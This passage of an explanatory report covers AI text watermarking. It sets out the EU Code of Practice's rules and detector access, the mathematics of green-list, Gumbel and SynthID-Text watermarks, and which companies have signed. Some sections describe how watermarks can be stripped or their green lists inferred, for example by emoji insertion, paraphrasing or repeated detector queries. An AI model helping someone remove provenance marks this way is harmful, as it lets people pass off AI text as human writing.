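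The Code requires signatories to achieve a "high level" of reliability and "low error rates", but sets no figure for either. For effectiveness, it explicitly rules out a quantitative measure and suggests panel studies, in which people try to interpret the results. Two companies could therefore report low error rates from tests on different texts, and an outsider could not tell which watermark was better.

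A company's marks have to meet the Code's requirements in combination, not individually. For a Word file, the watermark can make up for stripped metadata. A chat answer has no second mark, so its watermark has to meet the requirements alone.

### Who can use the detectors

Signatories must offer a free detector, either as software, as an online service or as public instructions for building one. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for very heavy use if their detector is expensive to run. Authorities, media, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get unlimited free access. As a rule, the public must be able to use the detector if they may see the content.

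Watermarks in free-form text are an exception. Because they are less reliable and their results can mislead, a company may restrict this part of its detector to verified experts with a legitimate need. Journalists, researchers and schools can qualify, but the shop that receives the complaint letter might have no way to check it. The restriction fits poorly with the Guidelines, under which people who may come across a text should have a means of detection. Bontcheva and colleagues intend it to last only until better methods become established.

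Even someone with access may not know which company's chatbot wrote the letter, and each company has its own detector. Signatories therefore have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. They can use a standard access method that lets one tool send the text to several companies' detectors, or join a shared detector that any other signatory may use. They can also add a public "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to try, or find another solution that works about as well.

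For free-form text, a signpost would probably have to be hidden in the characters or words, because there is no file to hold it. If companies put it in the choice of words, they would add a second pattern to text that already contains a watermark. The Code requires only that the signpost not weaken other watermarks or create new risks of misuse.

Puccetti had proposed something similar to the common access method. A trusted authority would run a central website that first checks a text for signed metadata and, if it finds none, passes the text to each participating company's detector. Participants in a Commission workshop in September 2025 thought this might demand too much of providers, so the study also describes a version with several independent operators. Companies would find that version easier to join, but users might have to try more than one website.

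### What changes when a company signs

The European Commission issued an opinion on 8 July 2026 that the Code is adequate, and the AI Board endorsed it the next day, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's briefing *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). For companies that sign, this mainly changes what the authorities examine. The Commission has announced that supervisors will focus on whether signatories have carried out the Code's measures. It warns that different national authorities will each assess the methods of companies that comply by other means. A provider with an unusual watermark might therefore have to defend it to several authorities.

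Signing the Code adds no duties to those in the AI Act, but it commits a company to particular ways of fulfilling them. Signatories must carry out the measures introduced with "will", but can choose whether to follow those introduced with "may" or "encouraged". The Commission describes this route as "legally certain", but the certainty is mostly procedural, since the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the expected measures can change.

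### Whether the rules ask too much

In its commentary on the March draft, aicentral objected that the marking technology the Code requires "does not exist at scale". The newsletter cited an academic audit of 50 generative AI systems, only eight of which used invisible watermarks, and a Microsoft report from February 2026, which concluded that no single method can reliably separate AI content from authentic media at scale. Much of this evidence concerns images and other files, and all of it predates the legal deadlines. For text, Puccetti found that no major provider offered a user-friendly tool for recognising its own chatbot's writing at the time of the study. Google came closest with SynthID, whose detection service had a waiting list in August 2025.

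Better engineering may not close the gap. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any strong watermark without spoiling the text. But Puccetti notes that watermarks could withstand this attack in later experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues, so the proof does not settle how robust watermarks can be in practice.

The legal reply to the objection is that providers must meet the four requirements only as far as technically feasible. The Code makes such allowances for text. It exempts very short answers, accepts a single layer of marking, lets companies restrict detectors to experts and postpones interoperability.

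This answers the objection that the law requires the impossible, but it does not make a weak watermark more useful to the person who receives the letter. It also leaves room for dispute over what the available techniques can achieve, and for now much of the evidence will come from companies' own tests. Common benchmarks endorsed by the AI Office could narrow that dispute, but the Code sets no date for them.

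## Watermarks that make some words more likely

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the first text watermarks designed for language models. Each time the model generates a token, the watermark raises the probability of part of the vocabulary. The software labels the favoured tokens green and the others red, but these colours don't appear in the text.

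Their simplest version bans red tokens. Before each token, the software randomly splits the vocabulary into a green half and a red half, and the model can choose only from the green half. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use a red token about half the time, so the chance of writing 16 tokens in a row without one is 1 in 65,536. This makes detection easy, but it can spoil the text. After "Barack", the next token is almost always "Obama", and if "Obama" happens to be red, the model has to write something else. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore stopped banning red tokens and made green ones more likely instead. Researchers usually mean this softer version when they say "green-list watermark".

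### How the green list changes a choice

For each new token, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model computes its usual score for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The software feeds the preceding token (or several of them) and the secret key into a hash function. The result is a number that looks random but always comes out the same for the same input.
3. A random number generator starts from that number and sorts the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
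4. The software adds a constant δ (delta) to the score of every green token, converts all the scores into probabilities and draws the next token as usual.

It then starts again, with new lists that depend on the token it has just written.

The effect on the probabilities follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. Let *p*ᵢ be a token's probability without the watermark and *P* the combined probability of all the green tokens. At a temperature of 1, the new probability is

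The watermark changes a token's probability from *p*ᵢ to *p*ᵢ · e^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1) *P*) if the token is green, and to *p*ᵢ / (1 + (e^δ − 1) *P*) if it is red.

A common setting is δ = 2, which makes e^δ about 7.4. The table shows this setting applied to the sentence "The weather was cold and ..." with two different green lists.

| Next word | No watermark | Only "wet" is green | "Grey" and "clear" are green |
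|---|---|---|---|
| wet | 30% | 76% | 10% |
| windy | 25% | 9% | 9% |
| grey | 20% | 7% | 51% |
| damp | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| clear | 10% | 3% | 25% |

In both cases the watermark raises the combined probability of the green words from 30 per cent to 76 per cent. Words of the same colour keep the same probabilities relative to each other, so "grey" remains twice as likely as "clear". At this setting, no word can become more than 7.4 times as likely as before, or less than 1/7.4 as likely, so a word the model would almost never have used remains very rare.

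The watermark barely changes the probability of a nearly certain word. If the model gives a red word a probability of 99.9 per cent and all its rivals are green, that probability falls to about 99.3 per cent. The model then picks another word about once in 136 times instead of once in 1,000. Less certain words can change considerably more. A red word with a probability of 90 per cent falls to 55 per cent if all its rivals are green.

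Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw the same pattern in actual texts. In one test, the prompt broke off partway through a sports report, and the model continued with a player's quotation that it had apparently memorised. The opening of its answer was identical with and without the watermark, and the detector did not detect the watermark. The watermark was also too weak to detect in a list of ice hockey results, where the format of dates and scores left little choice of wording. A green-list watermark thus changes wording mainly where several words would fit.

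### How the detector counts

To test a text, the detector uses the key to rebuild the green list for each position and counts how many tokens are green. It then compares the count with what chance would produce:

*z* = (green count − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens. Without a watermark, about γ*T* of them should be green. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance fluctuations around γ*T*, so *z* measures the surplus of green tokens in standard deviations.

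Puccetti illustrates the test with a model that continues an encyclopaedia passage about the diamondback terrapin, a North American turtle. Half the vocabulary is green. The watermarked continuation has 72 green tokens out of 100, where chance would produce about 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so *z* = 22 / 5 = 4.4. The unmarked continuation has 51 green tokens out of 91, where chance would produce about 45.5 with a standard deviation of about 4.8, so *z* is 1.15.

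With a threshold of 4, the detector reports a watermark in the first text and none in the second. If the colours behaved like independent coin tosses, an unmarked text would exceed this threshold about 3 times in 100,000. The unmarked text about the terrapin was 56 per cent green by chance, and the marked one still contained 28 red tokens. A small majority of green tokens is therefore not enough to identify a watermark. A text of 100 tokens needs 70 green ones to reach the threshold, while one of 400 needs 240, or 60 per cent.

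Words in real text are not independent of each other, so repetition can make a person's writing look watermarked. If "Obama" is on the green list used after "Barack", an article that repeats the name twenty times gets twenty green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each repeated combination only once. This can also help the detector recognize marked text, because the model usually has little choice of words in a repeated phrase, so the phrase carries little of the watermark.

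They also worked out how many green tokens a marked text should contain. For this they used a variant of entropy that they called spike entropy, which is low when one or a few tokens hold most of the probability:

*S* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ / (1 + *m* *p*ᵢ), with *m* = (1 − γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

The expected share of green tokens is at least γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ) times the average of *S*. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, this minimum is 50 per cent when the model has no choice of token, the same as for unmarked text, and rises to 88 per cent when very many tokens are equally likely. In the team's tests on news-like texts of 200 tokens, the theory predicted an average of at least 142 green tokens, and the actual average was about 160. The detector needs 129 green tokens at that length, and it recognised 98.4 per cent of the marked texts. Most of the texts it missed had low entropy.

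### Strength against distortion

A provider can make the watermark easier to find by increasing δ, but this also changes the model's choices more. The next table compares three settings. The middle columns are calculated from the formula above. The last two show how many marked texts of about 200 tokens the detector found in the experiments of Kirchenbauer and colleagues, with a threshold of 4.

| δ | A lone green word at 30% rises to | A red word at 99.9%, with green rivals, falls to | Found with γ = 0.5 | Found with γ = 0.25 |
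|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 99.7% | 76.7% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 76% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 98% | 87% | 99.6% | 100% |

Raising δ from 1 to 2 improves detection considerably. Raising it from 2 to 5 adds about one percentage point or less, but the watermark can then replace words that the model was almost sure of, which would produce errors in a sum or a name. At δ = 10, the nearly certain red word would keep a probability of only about 4 per cent, so the soft watermark would behave much like the original ban.

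The right value of δ also depends on the model. A follow-up study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), usually used δ = 2 and γ = 0.25. An experiment with Vicuna, a model tuned to follow instructions, needed δ = 4 for a strong enough watermark, because Vicuna's word choices tended to be more predictable than those of the underlying model. Commercial chatbots are also tuned to follow instructions, so results from untuned models may understate how much a watermark would change a chatbot's wording.

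With a smaller green list (a lower γ), each green token is stronger evidence of a watermark, because unmarked text contains fewer of them. At γ = 0.25, a text of 100 tokens needs only 43 green ones to reach the threshold, compared with 70 at γ = 0.5. But a smaller list is less likely to include a suitable word, and when it does, the extra probability goes to fewer candidates. In the table, the smaller list helps when δ is 2 or more but slightly hurts when δ is 1, because such a small boost often fails to make a green word the most likely choice. In the first study, a green list with a tenth of the vocabulary gave some of the best combinations of detection and perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text.

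### How many preceding words to hash

The third setting, *h*, is the number of preceding tokens that are hashed to determine the green list. The original experiments used only one. Every occurrence of "and" then leads to the same green list, so an attacker can work out from marked text which words the watermark makes more likely after it. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker would have to submit 2.5 billion tokens to the detector to tabulate every list if *h* is 1, and 125 trillion if *h* is 2. Partial lists for common words would take far less effort.

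A longer context protects the key better but makes the watermark more fragile. If five tokens determine each list, changing one word scrambles the lists for the next five positions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended a context of two or three tokens for the basic method. As an alternative, they suggested that providers keep several secret keys and pick one at random for each text. Simple word counts would then reveal much less, but the detector would have to try every key and correct for the added chance of a false match.

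The length of the context also affects wording. With a context of one token, the watermark makes the same tokens more likely to follow a given word every time it appears, and common words such as "and" or "the" appear often. In the follow-up study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured how often texts repeated sequences of words, and found that stronger watermarks with a one-token context made the texts more repetitive. Longer contexts mostly avoided this because the same sequence of several tokens seldom recurs, so the favoured tokens keep changing.

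Researchers have looked for ways to combine a long context with resistance to edits. One method in the follow-up study hashes each of the last four tokens separately and uses only the smallest result. If an editor removes two of the four, the token with the smallest hash still has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, which lets the detector find the right list. A version that also included the candidate token in the hash produced texts about as varied as the one-token method and withstood paraphrasing better. *AutoMark* (2026) tested schemes that adapt the context to the text. One of them hashes only the preceding token if it is rare and the last two otherwise, since a rare token is unlikely to repeat the same list often.

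### One green list for every text

*Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) introduced Unigram-Watermark, which hashes no context. It draws one green list from the key and uses it for every token of every text. The nudge δ and the formula for *z* stay the same.

A fixed list makes the watermark harder to remove. When lists depend on the preceding token, replacing one word can change both its own colour and the next word's. With a fixed list it changes only its own, and Zhao and colleagues proved that their method withstands twice as many edits. With half the vocabulary green, 40 arbitrary edits to a text of 200 tokens can lower *z* by at most about 3.5. A user could also ask a chatbot to put an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis. This defeats lists that depend on the preceding token, because it removes the tokens that determined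 them, but it has no effect on a fixed list.

The fixed list also did better when ChatGPT rewrote watermarked continuations of Wikipedia passages. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the detector identified 87 per cent of the rewritten texts with the fixed list and 57 per cent with the original method. For answers to questions from Reddit, the figures were 44 and 33 per cent.

The disadvantage of a fixed list is that the model favours the same words everywhere. Without a watermark, the model in the weather example is twice as likely to write "wet" as "damp". If "damp" is on the green list and "wet" is not, then with δ = 2 the model becomes 3.7 times as likely to write "damp" as "wet". The watermark favours "damp" just as strongly in every weather report, novel and email produced with that key. If the list changed with the context, the model would favour "damp" after some words and "wet"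 after others, so much of the preference would even out over a long text. With a fixed list, an attentive reader might eventually notice the preference, although no single sentence would look odd.

An attacker could look for this bias by comparing word frequencies. Zhao and colleagues simulated such an attack with 700,000 tokens of marked text and several collections of human writing. The comparison gave some information about the green list but could not reliably identify its words. They suggested that a provider could also change the list from time to time, which would change which words the watermark makes more likely.

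A fixed list also makes the detector more sensitive to repetition. If "turtle" is green, every use of it in an article about turtles counts as green, even if a person wrote the article. Zhao and colleagues showed that the risk of a false alarm depends on how varied the text is, and they used a threshold of 6 instead of 4 in their experiments. They also described a detector that counts each distinct word only once.

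Their tests show why distortion shouldn't be judged by averages. On continuations of Wikipedia passages, the average perplexity stayed between 18 and 20 as δ rose from 1 to 10, a very strong watermark. But the spread around that average nearly tripled, so some texts probably changed much more than the average implies.

### From research to products

Changing the green list with the context removes much of the systematic preference for particular words, but it does not restore the model's original probabilities. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 90 per cent and another 10 per cent, and each word is equally likely to be green or red. If both have the same colour, their probabilities stay the same. If only the likelier word is green, its probability rises to 98.5 per cent, and if only the less likely word is green, the likelier word's probability falls to 55 per cent. Averaged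 over all four combinations, the likelier word has a probability of 83 per cent instead of 90. Even over a very large number of texts and keys, the watermark therefore makes the model choose its second-best word somewhat more often.

Green-list watermarks led to much of the research on marking AI text, and researchers still use them as a standard comparison. *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026), for example, uses one to represent its family, with a detector that calculates the exact probability of the green count instead of using the approximation behind *z*.

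The best-known deployed watermarks use the key to settle the random draw instead of adding a bonus to some words, with the aim of leaving the model's average probabilities intact. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its SynthID watermark for text in the Gemini app and website, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) confirms that Claude uses a version of the same method, SynthID-Text. Anthropic traces this family of watermarks to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which came before the green-list paper.

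## Watermarks that change only how random choices are made

Scott Aaronson devised this kind of watermark in the autumn of 2022, while working at OpenAI. That November, he outlined in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* how a secret key could determine the random choice of each token without any difference visible to users.

Detection is difficult if the software lays the candidate words along a line from 0 to 1, as in ordinary sampling, and picks one with a number derived from the key. To check that choice later, a detector would have to reconstruct the line, which requires the model and the user's prompt. Someone who finds a paragraph in an email has neither. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson considers this the main technical problem that the scheme solved.

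### Aaronson's rule

The solution is to give each candidate token its own number *r* between 0 and 1. A pseudorandom function computes *r* from the key, the last few tokens and the candidate token, and the result looks random to anyone without the key. The software then picks the token with the largest value of *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for that token. Aaronson never published a paper on the scheme but explained the rule in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023).

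Suppose the model has to choose between two words to describe the weather:

| Next word | Probability *p* | Number *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| grey | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.410 |

"Grey" wins, although the model gives it a lower probability. Different preceding words would give different numbers, and "overcast" would have won here with any *r* above about 0.586. The exponent 1/*p* lowers a word's score more when the word is less likely. A word with a probability of 0.001 would need an *r* above 0.999 to beat "grey".

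Over many contexts, "overcast" is chosen in exactly 60 per cent of such cases. If "overcast" were given three random numbers and "grey" two, each of the five would be equally likely to be the largest, so the largest would belong to "overcast" three times out of five. Aaronson's rule gives the same odds with one number per word, because a random number raised to the power 1/3 has the same distribution as the largest of three random numbers, and one raised to the power 1/2 has the same distribution as the largest of two.

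The general proof works for any number of tokens:

1. The number *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The probability that *r*^(1/*p*) is below some value *x* is therefore the probability that *r* is below *x*^*p*, which is *x*^*p* itself.
2. If token *i* scores *x*, it wins when all the others score less. The probability of this is the product of their individual probabilities, *x*^(1 − *p*ᵢ), because the probabilities of the other tokens add up to 1 − *p*ᵢ.
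3. The probability density of token *i* scoring *x* is *p*ᵢ *x*^(*p*ᵢ − 1). Multiplied by the result of step 2, this gives *p*ᵢ for every *x*. Adding it up over all *x* from 0 to 1 also gives *p*ᵢ.

### How a detector recognises the choices

A detector with the key can recalculate *r* for every token in a text. It doesn't need the model's probabilities, because *r* depends only on the key and the tokens themselves. Aaronson's detection score adds up one term per token:

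Score = Σₜ ln(1 / (1 − *r*ₜ))

*MirrorMark* (2026) explains that the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in unmarked text and tend to be larger in marked text. An unmarked token adds 1 to the score on average. If the model chose a marked token from *k* equally likely ones, its *r* was the largest of *k* random numbers, and the token adds 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*k* on average. This comes to 1.5 for two options, 2.08 for four and 2.93 for ten. A token that the model was certain to choose adds 1 on average, as in unmarked text.

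A text of 100 tokens, each chosen from four equally likely ones, would therefore score about 208. An unmarked text of that length would score about 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Real text usually offers less choice, so the detector needs more of it. Aaronson proved that the required number of tokens grows in proportion to

(1 / *H*²) · log(1 / α)

where *H* is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable probability of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the length needed, but reducing the error from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent only doubles it. OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal.

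A drawback of the rule is that it always makes the same choice when the key, the context and the probabilities are the same, so a user who asks the same question twice gets the same answer. Aaronson suggested mixing in some ordinary random choices, though this would weaken the watermark. Researchers now usually call the method Gumbel sampling, and they compare later watermarks with it.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

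Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text replaces Aaronson's rule with a knockout tournament between possible next tokens. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published the method in *Nature*. For each new token, it works as follows:

1. The model computes its probabilities, and the software makes any usual adjustments, such as for temperature.
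2. The software hashes the secret key and the last four tokens into a number called the seed.
3. For each round of the tournament, the seed gives every token in the vocabulary a *g*-value of 0 or 1, with equal chances.
4. The software randomly draws candidates according to the model's probabilities. A tournament of *m* rounds needs 2^*m* candidates, and the same token can appear several times.
5. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher *g*-value for that round advances, and a coin toss decides ties.
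6. The winners form new pairs and compete on the next round's *g*-values. The last one left becomes the next token.

Suppose the model is completing "For dessert we had fresh ..." and gives "mango" a probability of 50 per cent, "lychee" 30, "papaya" 15 and "durian" 5. A three-round tournament needs eight candidates. Drawing them with these probabilities might produce "mango" four times, "lychee" twice, and "papaya" and "durian" once each.

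| Round | Words with *g* = 1 | Matches | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lychee, durian | mango–lychee, mango–mango, papaya–durian, mango–lychee | lychee, mango, durian, lychee |
| 2 | mango, papaya | lychee–mango, durian–lychee | mango, lychee (by coin toss) |
| 3 | lychee, papaya | mango–lychee | lychee |

The model writes "lychee", whose *g*-values were 1, 0 and 1. A detector can later compute these three values from the key and the preceding words, without knowing which other fruits were candidates.

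Popular explanations often simplify this procedure. Slides by Raschka (2026), for example, describe watermarking as setting the random seed from the key and the preceding tokens, so that one seed always gives "overcast" and another always gives "grey". This description fits Aaronson's rule better than the SynthID-Text algorithm in *Nature*, where the seed fixes only the *g*-values. The draw, the pairings and the coin tosses remain random, so the same seed can lead to different words.

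### One round in numbers

A single round with two candidates shows how the probabilities change. If "lychee" and "durian" have a *g*-value of 1 and the other two fruits have 0, "mango" can win in only two ways. Both candidates can be "mango", with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or "mango" can be drawn against "papaya" and win the coin toss, with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.15 × ½ = 0.075. The probability of choosing "mango" therefore falls from 50 to 32.5 per cent.

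The same reasoning gives a formula for every token. Let *p*(*x*) be the model's probability for token *x*, and *G* the combined probability of all tokens with a *g*-value of 1. If *x* itself has a 1, there are three ways for it to win:

- Both candidates are *x*, with probability *p*(*x*)².
- The other candidate has a 0, so *x* beats it. This has a probability of 2*p*(*x*)(1 − *G*).
- The other candidate is a different token with a 1, and *x* wins the coin toss. This has a probability of *p*(*x*)(*G* − *p*(*x*)).

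These add up to *p*(*x*)(2 − *G*). A token with a 0 wins only against itself or by a coin toss against another token with a 0, which gives *p*(*x*)² + *p*(*x*)(1 − *G* − *p*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*)(1 − *G*). One equation covers both cases:

*p*′(*x*) = *p*(*x*)(1 + *g*(*x*) − *G*)

The table shows it applied to the four fruits. *G* is 0.35 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, where all the *g*-values are reversed.

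| Next word | No watermark | "Lychee" and "durian" have *g* = 1 | "Mango" and "papaya" have *g* = 1 | Average of the two cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mango | 50% | 32.5% | 67.5% | 50% |
| lychee | 30% | 49.5% | 10.5% | 30% |
| papaya | 15% | 9.75% | 20.25% | 15% |
| durian | 5% | 8.25% | 1.75% | 5% |

The averages match the original probabilities exactly. Every assignment of the *g*-values has an equally likely counterpart with the 0s and 1s swapped. Swapping them turns *g*(*x*) into 1 − *g*(*x*) and *G* into 1 − *G*, so the factor 1 + *g*(*x*) − *G* becomes 1 − *g*(*x*) + *G*. The two factors add up to 2, so their average is 1 and the average of *p*′(*x*) is *p*(*x*).

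The same result follows without algebra. The seed is equally likely to favour either of two different tokens, so over many seeds each match is like a fair coin toss between two tokens drawn from the model. Tossing a coin between two random draws gives the same probabilities as drawing once. Each round uses independent *g*-values, so this holds for any number of rounds.

Green-list watermarks lack this property. Even the two-candidate tournament preserves the probabilities only on average over random seeds; a particular seed changes them, as the two middle columns show. Dathathri and colleagues call this preservation on average "single-token non-distortion", the weakest of several senses in which a watermark can leave a model's writing unchanged.

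### What later rounds add

Dathathri and colleagues used 30 rounds in most of their experiments. Carrying out those rounds literally would require drawing 2³⁰ candidates, over a billion, for every token. The software can instead apply the equation 30 times, using each round's probabilities as input for the next, and then pick one token from the final probabilities. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) also describes SynthID-Text as a series of changes to the probabilities.

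Each round leaves less choice for the next. Without a watermark, two independent draws from the fruit example produce the same fruit 36.5 per cent of the time. Averaged over all 16 ways of assigning *g*-values to the four fruits, one round raises this figure to 41.2 per cent. This quantity, the collision probability *C*, determines how strong a trace the next round can leave. The token that the model finally writes has an average *g*-value of

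½ + ¼(1 − *C*)

for a given round, where *C* is the collision probability just before it. For the fruits, this gives 0.659 in the first round and 0.647 in the second. The figure continues to fall towards 0.5, the value for unmarked text, as one fruit becomes nearly certain.

After 30 rounds of SynthID-Text, the seed almost completely determines most word choices. If two words are equally likely, two ordinary draws differ half the time, but two draws with the same seed and 30 rounds differ at most about one time in ten. SynthID-Text is still less rigid than Aaronson's rule, which would give the same word every time.

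*More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proved that this decline affects every watermark that combines several layers and preserves the average probabilities. Weakening each layer leaves more entropy for the others, which improved detection and robustness in the paper's experiments.

The simplest SynthID-Text detector averages the *g*-values over all *T* tokens and *m* rounds:

Score = (1 / *mT*) Σₜ Σₗ *g*ₗ(*x*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

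Here *r*ₜ is the seed for token *x*ₜ and *l* is the round. With 30 rounds, a text of 200 tokens has 6,000 *g*-values. In unmarked text, about 3,000 of them should be 1, with a standard deviation of about 39. A text with 3,180 ones has an average *g*-value of only 0.53, but that is more than four standard deviations above chance.

A plain average gives the weak later rounds as much influence as the first. Omidi, Dong and Wang (2026), in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System*, analysed mathematically how the number of rounds affects a plain-average score. Dathathri and colleagues also proposed a weighted average, which counts later rounds less (*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, 2025). The goodness-of-fit study found that the plain and weighted averages performed almost equally well, especially at high temperatures.

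A third detector, which Dathathri and colleagues used for most of their tests, is trained on examples of marked and unmarked text to estimate the probability that a text has the watermark. It performs better but depends on the examples. *TextSeal* (2026) instead uses a statistical test with a calculated threshold, on the grounds that a false positive in a legal setting can amount to a wrongful accusation.

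### When the same words come up again

The seed depends on the last four tokens, so it repeats whenever they do. If a long recipe collection contained "add a pinch of" five times, the same *g*-values would favour the same ingredients each time. This repeated bias can degrade a text or even trap it in a loop.

SynthID-Text therefore keeps a list of the contexts it has already used. When a context comes up again, the software draws the next token without a watermark. In the recipes, only the ingredient after the first "add a pinch of" would carry the mark. This technique, called repeated context masking, comes from earlier work by Hu and colleagues.

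Dathathri and colleagues proved that masking within one answer extends the guarantee from single tokens to the whole answer. Averaged over random keys, the model is as likely to write any particular text as it would be without the watermark. But in most of the experiments, the software cleared the list after each answer, so the next user who asked for a recipe could get the same preference after "add a pinch of". This can make separate answers more alike.

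Keeping the list for longer protects a series of answers in the same way, but it requires more computation and leaves more tokens unmarked, because common phrases soon appear on the list. A company can therefore balance detection against variety by changing how long it keeps the list, without changing the tournament.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, notes that the public reference code starts each answer with an empty list of contexts, so a phrase the model copies from the user's question counts as new. Desyatirikov wrote a variant that first adds the prompt's contexts to the list, and tested it on an open model. When the model copied a number from the prompt, the word after it no longer carried a watermark, but the watermark worked normally when the model composed the number itself. Both versions are recognisably SynthID-Text, and Anthropic has not disclosed which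 rules Claude follows.

### The non-distortionary and distortionary settings

Dathathri and colleagues describe two ways to configure the tournament. In the non-distortionary setting, two candidates compete in each match, so the average probabilities stay the same. In the distortionary setting, three or more compete, which strengthens the watermark but changes these probabilities.

This happens because copies of the same token share a *g*-value. Suppose the three candidates are "mango", "mango" and "lychee". A fair draw would choose "lychee" one time in three. In the tournament, "lychee" wins whenever it alone has a *g*-value of 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Half the time both words have the same *g*-value, and "lychee" then wins a third of the draws. In total it wins 5 times out of 12, or about 42 per cent, so the rarer word in such a match gains at the expense of the more common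 one.

If a model gives two words probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, one round with three competitors lowers the likelier word's average probability to 88.2 per cent, and a second round lowers it to about 86.7 per cent. Like a green list, this setting makes the model choose the less likely word somewhat more often.

In return, the chosen tokens have higher *g*-values. In the fruit example, "lychee" and "durian" have a combined probability of 35 per cent. If both have a *g*-value of 1, a round with two competitors raises this to about 58 per cent, and a round with three to about 73 per cent. The mathematical supplement to the *Nature* paper proves that each additional competitor strengthens the bias, unless the model has only one possible token.

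Dathathri and colleagues compared how well watermarks could be detected in answers that three small open models gave to questions calling for explanations of several sentences. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, SynthID-Text's non-distortionary setting identified more marked texts of a given length than Gumbel sampling did. The advantage was larger at low temperatures, where the models had less choice, and shrank as entropy rose. On texts of 200 tokens, the distortionary setting identified substantially more than a green-list watermark that raised perplexity by the same amount.

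The developers ran these tests themselves, but all the watermarks used the same four-token context and the same masking, so the differences came from how each method selects tokens and scores the text. Google DeepMind chose the non-distortionary setting for Gemini after testing it on live traffic.

Speed is another reason for companies to prefer that setting. Many services use speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. DeepMind developed two ways to combine this with a watermark. The first preserves detection but may slow the model down, while the second preserves speed but may weaken detection. The second is guaranteed to preserve full speed only if the watermark leaves the average next-token probabilities unchanged. The tournament itself adds little time. On one test system, 30 rounds increased the time per token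 by 0.57 per cent, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds.

### Two watermarks in one tournament

Because the rounds share a limited amount of entropy, a provider can also divide them between two watermarks. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this to detect the kind of forgery that Puccetti describes, in which someone deletes the word "not" from medical advice and the watermark survives.

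Their method, called Cocktail, uses 30 rounds with two candidates per match. In some rounds the *g*-values depend on the preceding token, so an edit affects only the words next to it. In the others they depend on all the text so far, so an edit disturbs everything after it. If a detector finds the watermark from the first group of rounds but not the one from the second, it reports that the text came from the model and that someone has changed it.

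Feng and colleagues tested this on two small models by replacing 5 or 10 per cent of the tokens or by reversing the sentiment of a text. Their detector recognised between 89.5 and 100 per cent of the altered texts, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent on unaltered ones. The recognition rate for the ordinary watermarks they tested was at most 23.1 per cent.

The balance depends on how many rounds each watermark gets. In one test, giving the edit-resistant watermark four fifths of the rounds instead of half raised the share of paraphrased texts it identified from 82.0 to 92.4 per cent, while detection of reversed sentiment fell only from 99.4 to 97.2 per cent. A missing "not" in the last sentence could still go undetected, because too few words follow it for the second watermark to break down.

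## What AI companies have put into use

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code of Practice, up from about 190 at the end of July. The European Commission (2026) lists 103 under the section for providers and 219 under the section for deployers, so 56 signed both sections. The deployers include the airline Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania.

The provider section of the Code contains the promise to watermark text. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as smaller model developers such as Aleph Alpha and Cohere. The Code covers fewer than 103 chatbots because companies that supply only models or marking tools can also sign, and some signatories, such as Black Forest Labs, work with images.

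Amazon, Apple, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance are not on the list. Article 50 still applies to them if they offer generative AI in the EU, but they have to show that they comply by other means. Companies that are not on the list may still deliver marked text. For example, Amazon's cloud service resells Claude, and Claude's text carries Anthropic's watermark there too.

### Why OpenAI held back its first watermark

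Google has watermarked text from the Gemini app and website since 2024. By August 2024, OpenAI had had a watermark and a detector ready for about a year, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*. People inside the company disagreed about releasing them, which seemed responsible but could hurt OpenAI's business. In a company survey, almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if its text were watermarked, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*.

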